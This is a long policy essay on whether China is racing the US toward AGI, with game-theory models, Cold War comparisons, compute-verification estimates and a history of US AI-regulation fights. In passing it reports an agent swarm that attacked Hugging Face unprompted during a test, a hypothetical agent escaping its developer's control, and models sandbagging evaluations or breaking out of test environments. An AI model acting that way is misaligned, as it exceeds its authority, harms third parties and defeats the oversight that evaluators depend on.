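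Williams's account of the policy suggests a broad push across many industries rather than a race to build one kind of machine. Local governments provided two-thirds of China's public spending on science and technology in 2022. The city of Hefei runs twelve state-backed investment funds, which support industries including electric vehicles and quantum computing. Even Moutai, a state-owned liquor company, set up funds to invest in semiconductors and biotechnology. Officials who back the favoured industries can hope for promotion, so money flows into whatever Xi has praised. This can build an industry very quickly, though Williams notes that falling property and tax revenues threaten the model.

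In April 2025 Xi devoted a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to AI. He called for a national effort to master advanced chips and basic software, and told officials to concentrate on applications. He also warned that AI brought unprecedented risks and asked for early warning and emergency response systems.

In August 2025 the State Council issued detailed guidelines for the AI Plus programme, with targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are for spreading AI through China's own economy. A government that expected superintelligence to arrive in 2028 and decide everything would have little reason to set adoption targets for 2030, though it might do so to hide a superintelligence programme or because its officials disagree.

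China's spending on chips is the most common evidence for a race. In May 2024 China set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) of public money to invest over several years. The four largest American cloud companies plan to spend almost 14 times as much in 2026 alone. More importantly, China would want its own chip industry whether or not it was racing to AGI, because the United States can cut off foreign supplies.

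China's purchases of American chips are better evidence of whether it is racing. A country that expected the next two years to be decisive would buy every good chip it could get. But US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for Nvidia's H200 while they built up their own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending his government's chip policy, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips before it stopped shipping them. Still, the slow start to H200 sales fits a government that puts long-term self-sufficiency ahead of speed.

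Chinese labs appear to be in more of a hurry. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has made AGI his company's goal and complained in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective in early 2025, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among established companies that openly aim for superintelligence. These ambitions closely resemble those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Talk of AGI also helps companies in both China and the US raise money and hire researchers.

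By the autumn of 2026, official Chinese documents had begun to address some of the dangers that worry American labs. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Beijing released in September, explicitly covers the risk of losing control of AI. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), said that self-improving AI would require international cooperation. People in Chinese AI take the possibility of superintelligence seriously. That could lead them to race for it or to fear it, and in the United States the same companies have done both.

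Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That seems right for the state, though it could change. China's government is competing hard to build an AI industry that foreigners can't cut off, and its best labs want to reach AGI. But there is no public sign that the government has set up a national programme for those labs to reach it first. Outsiders might not see such a programme, so nobody should be highly confident that none exists.

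### How belief in a race can start one

A security dilemma arises when the steps one country takes to make itself safer make another feel less safe. The second country responds with precautions of its own, which the first takes as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up in more danger even if both wanted only security. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950.

Export controls can lead to a cycle of escalation. The US government restricts chip exports because it fears what the Chinese military will do with the chips. The Chinese government sees an attempt to hold China back and invests heavily in its own chipmakers. American officials then cite that spending as evidence that China is racing, and tighten the controls. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in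 other countries. Three days later, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, partly to discuss AI safety.

David Edelman, another contributor to the Brookings collection, recalls that around 2020 serious defence officials in Washington and Beijing each suspected the other country of putting AI in or near its nuclear command systems, even though AI was then plainly too unreliable for the job. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Edelman gives much of the credit to unofficial meetings of experts, which continued when formal contacts had almost stopped.

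Such mistakes are easier to make with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, governments cannot count it as they count planes or missiles. The two sides may disagree about who is ahead, and hidden cyberattacks could leave a country weaker than it knows. Even an unfounded fear that AI will allow a disarming first strike could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

A small example from game theory shows how much depends on belief. Suppose each country can race or hold back. The invented numbers below measure how good each outcome is for the country making the choice.

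| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries like mutual restraint best, but each would do very badly if it held back alone. Let *p* be one country's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back.

- Value of holding back: 4*p*
- Value of racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. A country that sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is racing will therefore race too, even though it would prefer that neither did. Speeches about winning in one country can raise the other's estimate of that chance, which would give it a good reason to race.

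If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and reassurance on its own achieves nothing. People who expect the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance think racing alone is worth that much. Those who expect its makers to lose control of it would put the value well below 3. So the claim that China will not hold back depends partly on what Chinese leaders think a victory would be worth, and they have said very little about that in public.

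### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a gap of this kind before. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians and newspapers warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

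The missile gap was in America's favour. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union probably had about four operational missiles, and the United States had many times that number.

The analysts had mostly estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if Moscow made them its priority. Moscow had not done so, partly because its first missile was large, expensive and slow to fuel. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the mistake worse by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. Some Americans also had motives to believe him. The air force, for example, wanted more missiles of its own.

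Satellite photographs, which the United States began to collect in August 1960, did most to correct the mistaken belief in a Soviet missile lead. But that belief had helped to produce an arms race, and the build-up continued. Kennedy's administration went on to plan 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and in 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union built long-range missiles in large numbers, and by about 1970 it had more land-based ones than the United States.

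The comparison with AI is imperfect because Americans in the late 1950s thought they were behind when they were ahead, whereas today most believe they are ahead, and tests of the models support them. If there is a similar error now, it is more likely to be about China's intentions. Inferring that China is racing to AGI because it could mobilise for it moves from capability to action, as analysts did with Soviet factories.

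Governments can also underestimate a rival, as American intelligence did when it expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. The missile gap is a reason to look for better evidence about China, but it doesn't prove that a feared rival is always weaker than it seems.

### Whether China would hold back

After Amodei and other heads of American labs called for the United States and China to slow AI development together, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, criticised "fear-mongering" on 14 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, takes this as a sign that Xi had rejected the idea.

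That probably reads too much into Guo's remark. According to *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, he was answering a question about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. He did not say whether China would accept a mutual limit.

Other Chinese reactions were more hostile. Analysts told Global Times that the American companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into permanent rules. They pointed out that Amodei still supported export controls and a crackdown on distillation, so China would have to accept a limit on its pace while the United States kept restricting its access to chips. One said the aim was to "consolidate technological hegemony". Global Times is a state newspaper and chooses which analysts to quote, but their complaint is understandable and fits Salib's prediction that Beijing will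 refuse a deal that leaves it permanently second.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power and will not ask for American permission to speed up or slow down. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy, thought Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models, but that an agreement was a long way off because the two governments had not settled basic matters such as which models to test and how.

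The United States was not offering to hold back either. On the day Guo spoke, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. China has therefore not refused a formal American offer to slow down, and people who confidently say it would refuse one are making a prediction.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw a benefit for Washington even if the talks produced no limits, because the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese and American teams also discussed AI during trade consultations just before the next summit, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026).

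That summit took place in Washington in late September and produced two agreements on AI, neither of which slows AI development in either country. The governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

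The incident channel could still be useful. Without it, if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese networks from an American data centre, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the announcement left unclear which incidents would count and what each government would have to tell the other.

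The two governments described the agreement in different words. The White House announced that both sides would now refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the talks accordingly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both versions, and the Chinese one calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in a title, but it would matter in a treaty that limited only AI or only super intelligence.

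Bessent announced on about 10 November that the dialogue had begun, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026), although he told reporters that some "joint guardrails" were necessary.

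Bessent added that the presidents had agreed that humans should take part in military uses of AI, but he described the scope once as "any military decisions" that AI makes and once as only major operations. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI but no military agreement. Thorbecke called the reported agreement "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

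Xi gives up little by calling for safety in general terms, and a country that is behind has more to gain from a slowdown than one that is ahead. Chinese companies' actions are better evidence. Few used to publish anything about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to September 2026, which found that only 3.6% came with a safety report. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests of severe risks, and Moonshot has reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

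Moonshot's decision is a small example of a Chinese lab holding back a valuable capability without a treaty. It doesn't show that the lab would slow its research, and Chinese companies may have commercial or political reasons for holding capabilities back. But the Communist Party has a strong interest in controlling anything powerful inside China, whether or not it trusts the United States.

### What verification would require

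Neither country is likely to slow down just because the other promises to. In the example above, suppose again that racing alone is worth 5, so each country would like to cheat on an agreement to slow down. Suppose also that each country detects the other's cheating with probability *q* and, if it does, immediately starts racing too. A country that cheats then gets 2 if it is caught and 5 if it isn't.

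- Value of cheating: 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 3*q*
- Value of keeping the agreement: 4

A country does worse by cheating than by complying once *q* is above one-third. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the other country discovers the cheating in time to catch up. If the cheating country could win before anyone responded, getting caught would do it no harm, and no value of *q* would be high enough to deter it.

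Large amounts of compute are the easiest thing to check. Suppose a training run needs 5 × 10²⁶ calculations and an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice.

| Chips | Time to finish the run | Power needed, including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 5 months | About 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | About 4 years | About 14 megawatts |

The larger site uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes, so satellites and power records could probably reveal it. The smaller one could pass for an ordinary factory, but it would take too long to be much of a threat. This reasoning weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed fell to a third of its previous level each year, the small site could do the same job a year later in about 16 months.

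Inspectors who found a data centre would still need to know whether its chips were training a new frontier model or answering customers' questions. Both countries would worry that inspectors might steal model weights or learn about military work. The chips could keep tamper-resistant records that inspectors could check without seeing the data, but both governments would have to trust the hardware. That is difficult when one country designs most of the best chips and the other suspects it of hiding back doors in them.

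The inspectors would also need a reliable count of chips. Only a few factories can make advanced ones, which makes counting easier, but China does not want to declare the chips its companies have smuggled. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for smuggled chips, or some other way to count them without punishing their owners.

A limit on how capable models may become, such as the "speed limit" that Amodei proposed, would be harder to verify than a limit on compute. Epoch AI's score for a single Chinese model had an uncertainty equal to about nine months of progress. A developer could also keep a model secret or make it perform badly in tests on purpose. Inspectors would need access to unreleased models and the staff who work on them, and the two countries would have to agree on the tests.

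The nuclear powers faced a similar problem in the early 1960s. They could not agree on inspections to detect underground nuclear tests, so in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. A first AI agreement might likewise cover only very large training runs. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is much harder to verify, because an outsider watching a drone or a missile cannot tell whether a person approved its launch.

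## How the race argument has been used in fights over US AI rules

Congress, the states and the president have had to decide on AI safety rules without any agreement with China to limit how fast either country develops AI. In most fights over these rules since 2024, opponents have warned that the proposed rule would help China.

It is easy to show that people invoked China in these fights, but much harder to show that this changed the outcome. The best evidence would be a case in which a decision-maker cited the rivalry and had no other sufficient reason for the decision. By that test, the race argument has swayed President Trump more than Congress or state governors.

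| Fight | What was at stake | Outcome | Likely effect of the race argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety duties for developers of the largest models | California's governor vetoed it | Only voiced, since he gave other reasons |
| First Trump orders, January 2025 | Reports to the government on large models | Trump ended the requirement | Small, since he had already promised to |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | State rules of almost every kind | The House passed it and the Senate removed it | Voiced loudly, but it failed |
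| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | The same state rules | Trump ordered lawsuits and threatened funding | Probably changed the outcome |
| Slowdown plan, September 2026 | Binding limits on the pace of development | Trump refused and got a voluntary accord | Probably changed the outcome, together with his disbelief in the danger |
| Three bills, late 2026 | A federal regulator that could block models | None was law by 4 December | Too early to tell |

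### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

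Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He wanted federal rules instead, partly to protect "America's AI edge". Some investors and developers of open-weight models said they feared that American companies would stop releasing open models if they could be sued over what other people did with them, and that programmers would then build on Chinese ones.

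Wiener replied that the leading labs had already promised to do this kind of testing. He added that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so a developer could not escape it by moving to another state. The bill would also have helped protect the American lead by requiring developers to secure their models against theft by sophisticated attackers.

Both houses passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. He worried that smaller models could be just as dangerous and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he cared about keeping the industry there, but he did not base the veto on competition with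 China.

Newsom's later actions also suggest that China mattered little to him. In September 2025, months after DeepSeek had made Chinese competition front-page news, he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but leaves out the annual audits in SB 1047. As for the fear about open models, Chinese ones overtook American ones in downloads even though SB 1047 never became law, so American regulation can't have been the main cause.

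### Trump's first orders and the action plan

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of their safety tests, but did not require them to get permission to train or release anything. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan.

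Trump had a simpler reason to act than the rivalry implied by the language of dominance. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump would almost certainly have repealed it even if China had had no AI industry. The DeepSeek shock, which he called a wake-up call, came a few days after both orders.

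By July the race had become the official reason for the policy. In their foreword to the action plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that "the AI race is America's to win" and called the plan a "roadmap to victory". Under the plan, agencies were to find and remove rules that held AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding. The *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which Trump signed the same day, describes AI as a technology that will define growth, security and competitiveness "for decades to come". Trump used this official version of the long-term claim to justify selling chips and software abroad, which has little to do with safety rules.

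More than 90 labour, consumer and other groups responded with a "People's AI Action Plan". They accused the White House of letting technology companies write policy that would harm the public. They mostly argued about jobs, prices and pollution, and did not address the claims about China.

### The proposed ban on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI, and Congress had no federal rules ready to replace them.

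Senator Ted Cruz had made the case two weeks earlier at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". He argued that the US should beat China by innovating faster, and that European-style rules would get in the way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful models. Two years earlier, he had suggested to another Senate committee that the government license such models. Supporters of the ban also complained that fifty different sets of rules would be hard to obey, an argument that does not depend on competition with China.

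Opponents of the ten-year ban on state AI rules seldom disputed that the United States should stay ahead. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected that states would lose the power to protect their residents from harms such as deepfakes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in the New York Times that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so a ten-year ban was far too blunt. He wanted a federal transparency rule instead. Amodei used the two-year timetable to argue that the country could not go a decade without rules, whereas people who believe that the next two years will decide the race usually conclude that the government should stay out of the way.

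Cruz tried to save the ban by applying it only to states that took certain federal money. He then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, such as those protecting children. Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, withdrew her support within days. On 1 July the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

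The House vote is poor evidence that the race argument persuaded anyone, because the clause was a small part of an enormous bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. When senators voted on the clause by itself, concerns about state powers, children and musicians far outweighed concern about China.

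### The December 2025 order

Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn, hoping to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. Trump urged them on and warned that China would easily catch up if companies had to obey fifty states' laws. The attempt failed in early December.

Trump then acted alone. His order of 11 December described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and held that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he used indirect methods:

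- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list the state laws it considered too burdensome.
- States with such laws could lose some federal money for broadband.
- White House advisers would draft a federal law to override the states, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, objected that an executive order could not preempt state legislation. Eight days after Trump signed the order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The order may still have discouraged states with less money to spend on lawyers.

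This is one of the two clearest cases where the race argument seems to have mattered. Congress had refused twice, and Trump gave the rivalry as his main reason for going ahead anyway. He may also have wanted to please technology companies, which disliked state laws for ordinary commercial reasons. The White House (2026) later proposed a national framework that would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator. It was still a proposal in July 2026.

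### Rules in the name of the rivalry

Some politicians have used the rivalry to argue for stricter rules. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and senators from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release for their potential to help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It expired two weeks later when that Congress ended, so it shows only that politicians can use the language of dominance to promote safety laws as well as deregulation.

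Trump's action plan also contained some safeguards, though none placed binding duties on the labs that build frontier models. Under the plan, CAISI would test frontier models for national security risks and check Chinese models for censorship. Institutions receiving federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.

In June 2026, the government took its most forceful safety measure when it blocked Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. Trump had just signed an order that let companies decide whether the government reviewed their new models. On 10 June, days before the block, Amodei proposed mandatory testing and a legal power to block dangerous releases. His ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO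 says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that officials had to use export control law to impose the ban because the United States had no safety law for AI. Rules meant to keep technology from foreign rivals became the government's only way to restrain an American company in an emergency. The ban lasted twenty days. Parekh (2026) adds in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that outside experts thought the weakness that prompted it affected every frontier model, which suggests how arbitrary such a ban can be.

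The episode is hard to reconcile with the claim that the country cannot accept any delay. Twenty days is about a tenth of a six-month lead. The ban probably set the US back by less than that, because Anthropic could still do research while it could not sell those models. Even so, the administration evidently thought some risks justified a delay at one of the leading American labs.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

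In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the government to help build the tools to slow AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 8 September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Mok (2026), *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). His first post got 172 million views.

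Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

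He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

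1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and study how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need help from governments, partly because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.
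3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei based the first step on bank supervisors who work inside banks. According to Parekh, the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, except for redactions on grounds such as security, and could tell the public if a redaction hid something important. For the second step, Amodei preferred "checkpoints" based on what a model can do. For example, a model able to break out of the usual test environments would need certified evidence of safety before release. He thought companies could more easily evade limits on training compute or on their use of AI in research.

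The third step came with a list of four possible agreements, ordered from easiest to hardest. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the first three, and Parekh adds the fourth.

| Agreement with other governments | What it would involve | Amodei's view of the chances |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses | No country uses AI to make biological weapons or lets others do so | Feasible |
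| Testing before release | Countries test models for cyber and biological risks, perhaps through a global standards body | Harder, especially to enforce |
| "Speed limit" on self-improvement | Countries limit how fast AI systems build better AI systems | On the edge of possible |
| Full pause | All countries stop advancing the frontier | Unlikely any time soon |

Amodei compared the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country with a deterrent. He wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. This is plausible if both countries slow down equally, but if only one does, the treaties are a poor comparison. A country with enough missiles to retaliate does not need to match every new one its rival builds, whereas a lab that falls behind in AI self-improvement might fall further behind every month.

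### How China limits the plan

Amodei accepts much of the race argument. He agrees with Treasury secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger, because Chinese projects would run the risks he wants American labs to avoid and China could dominate democracies militarily. He would therefore let companies in democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China. He also wants strict export controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned his essay.

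If American labs slow down, the most time they can gain for safety before Chinese labs catch up is the length of their lead. Suppose they are seven months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese labs continue as before. The lead runs out after 14 months. In that time the Americans do seven months' worth of work, so they have gained seven months for safety. If they slow to 80% of full speed instead, the lead lasts 35 months, but they still gain only seven months, spread over a longer period.

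If the US leads by five to eight months, coordination among democracies cannot provide the year or two that Amodei wants. He would need either a larger lead, which explains his interest in export controls, or an agreement with China. This estimate is a little too pessimistic if Chinese labs make progress by copying American models, because they would slow down when American labs did.

Bauschard argues that the essay contradicts itself because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet imagines the same systems as obedient weapons of the Chinese state. This is a fair complaint about the essay's emphasis, but Amodei does say that Chinese projects might either lose control of their systems or keep control and use them for conquest. He gives little reason to think the second outcome is likely.

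### The replies

Altman agreed on the same day and promised that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported a slowdown. Altman thought the companies didn't need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also said he would welcome a federal framework of safety standards, though sixteen months earlier he had called government approval disastrous. OpenAI had endorsed mandatory national safety requirements a few days before Amodei's essay.

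Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the risks overblown. David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that would protect Anthropic from newer competitors. Sacks added that if the unreleased models were so frightening, the companies should slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

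Sacks had already voiced this suspicion in August, when he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that it all depended on what a regulation contained, and that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow down frontier companies like itself (Fortune, 2026).

Sacks's advice is hard to reconcile with his warning in June that overregulation could make the country lose its lead. A month lost to a voluntary slowdown reduces the lead as much as a month lost to a rule. He could answer that a voluntary slowdown lets each company judge for itself and leaves the others free to continue. But a company in a close contest might want a common rule for that reason, because it would lose customers to the others if it slowed down alone.

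Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, "We're leading China in AI," and said he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but accused "negative forces" of raising dangers that would never happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the idea of robots taking over the world a hoax. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever before called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

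Trump thus gave at least two reasons for refusing, and either might have been enough. If the dangers are a hoax, there is no reason to slow down even with a ten-year lead over China, and if whoever wins AI wins everything, many people would accept some real danger to win. The race argument probably affected the outcome, since he had relied on it for more than a year and put it first. But evidence that the dangers were real might have swayed him, as it seems to have done in June.

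Trump's statement also left out the possibility that China would slow down too, and gave no reason for not seeking an agreement. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a safety pact could work without trust if both countries agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. The Council on Foreign Relations was less hopeful about an earlier version of Anthropic's idea, which it called "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

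### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump brought the heads of the AI industry to the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

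Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump. Amodei called the accord only "a start". It included a version of his first step, as he later acknowledged, and vaguely mentioned future "laws or regulations". It did not limit the pace of development.

Trump had cited the race with China in rejecting a slowdown, but the accord shows that he didn't treat outside evaluators as a threat to the US lead. A limit on the pace of AI development directly reduces that lead, while an evaluator who reads a company's records takes up some staff time.

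### A speed limit in days

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and pacing frontier AI development in general. He still thought a pause would be wrong, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Amodei now gave specific time periods for his proposals. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it to improve future models. He proposed that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

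Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days almost too inadequate for words. He supposed, as an illustration, that a runaway process of self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude models. On that assumption the waits would add up as follows:

- Anthropic's own rule: 6 × 14 = 84 days, or a little under three months
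- The proposed law: 6 × 60 to 6 × 90 = 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months

The real delay would be shorter, because the company's staff could continue their research with older models during each wait. The voluntary rule would cause a delay well within the current American lead, but the legal rule could cause one longer than that lead, depending on how much the new models speed up research and how fast Chinese labs follow.

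In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China insisted on racing, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland takes Chinese competition as seriously as Trump does, but he responds to it by putting diplomacy first. The pause would reduce the American lead before anyone knew whether China would agree, so the plan's value depends on how likely a deal is and how quickly the labs could restart.

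### The bills of late 2026

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trump has cited the race with China in demanding relief from state rules, but none of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

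Of the three bills, the revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is the least open to the objection about China, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Evaluations would take some of a developer's time, but most labs already do them, and a company would face a long delay only if the government found its model dangerous enough to block.

Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In 2025, Altman said this kind of rule would be disastrous for the American lead. But a slow regulator would hurt sales more than research, since labs can use unreleased models internally. The more serious risk would be that foreign customers might choose a Chinese model that was already available.

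The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to Amodei's plan. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The race argument is strongest against this last provision, because a limit would use up the US lead unless China accepted one too. But the draft would allow a limit without requiring one, so a future government could offer to impose it if China did the same.

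Any of the bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law. The SAFE AI Act could also take effect too late, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and in September Amodei thought a dangerous swarm of agents might be 6 to 12 months away.

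## Who makes the race argument, what they stand to gain and what the public thinks

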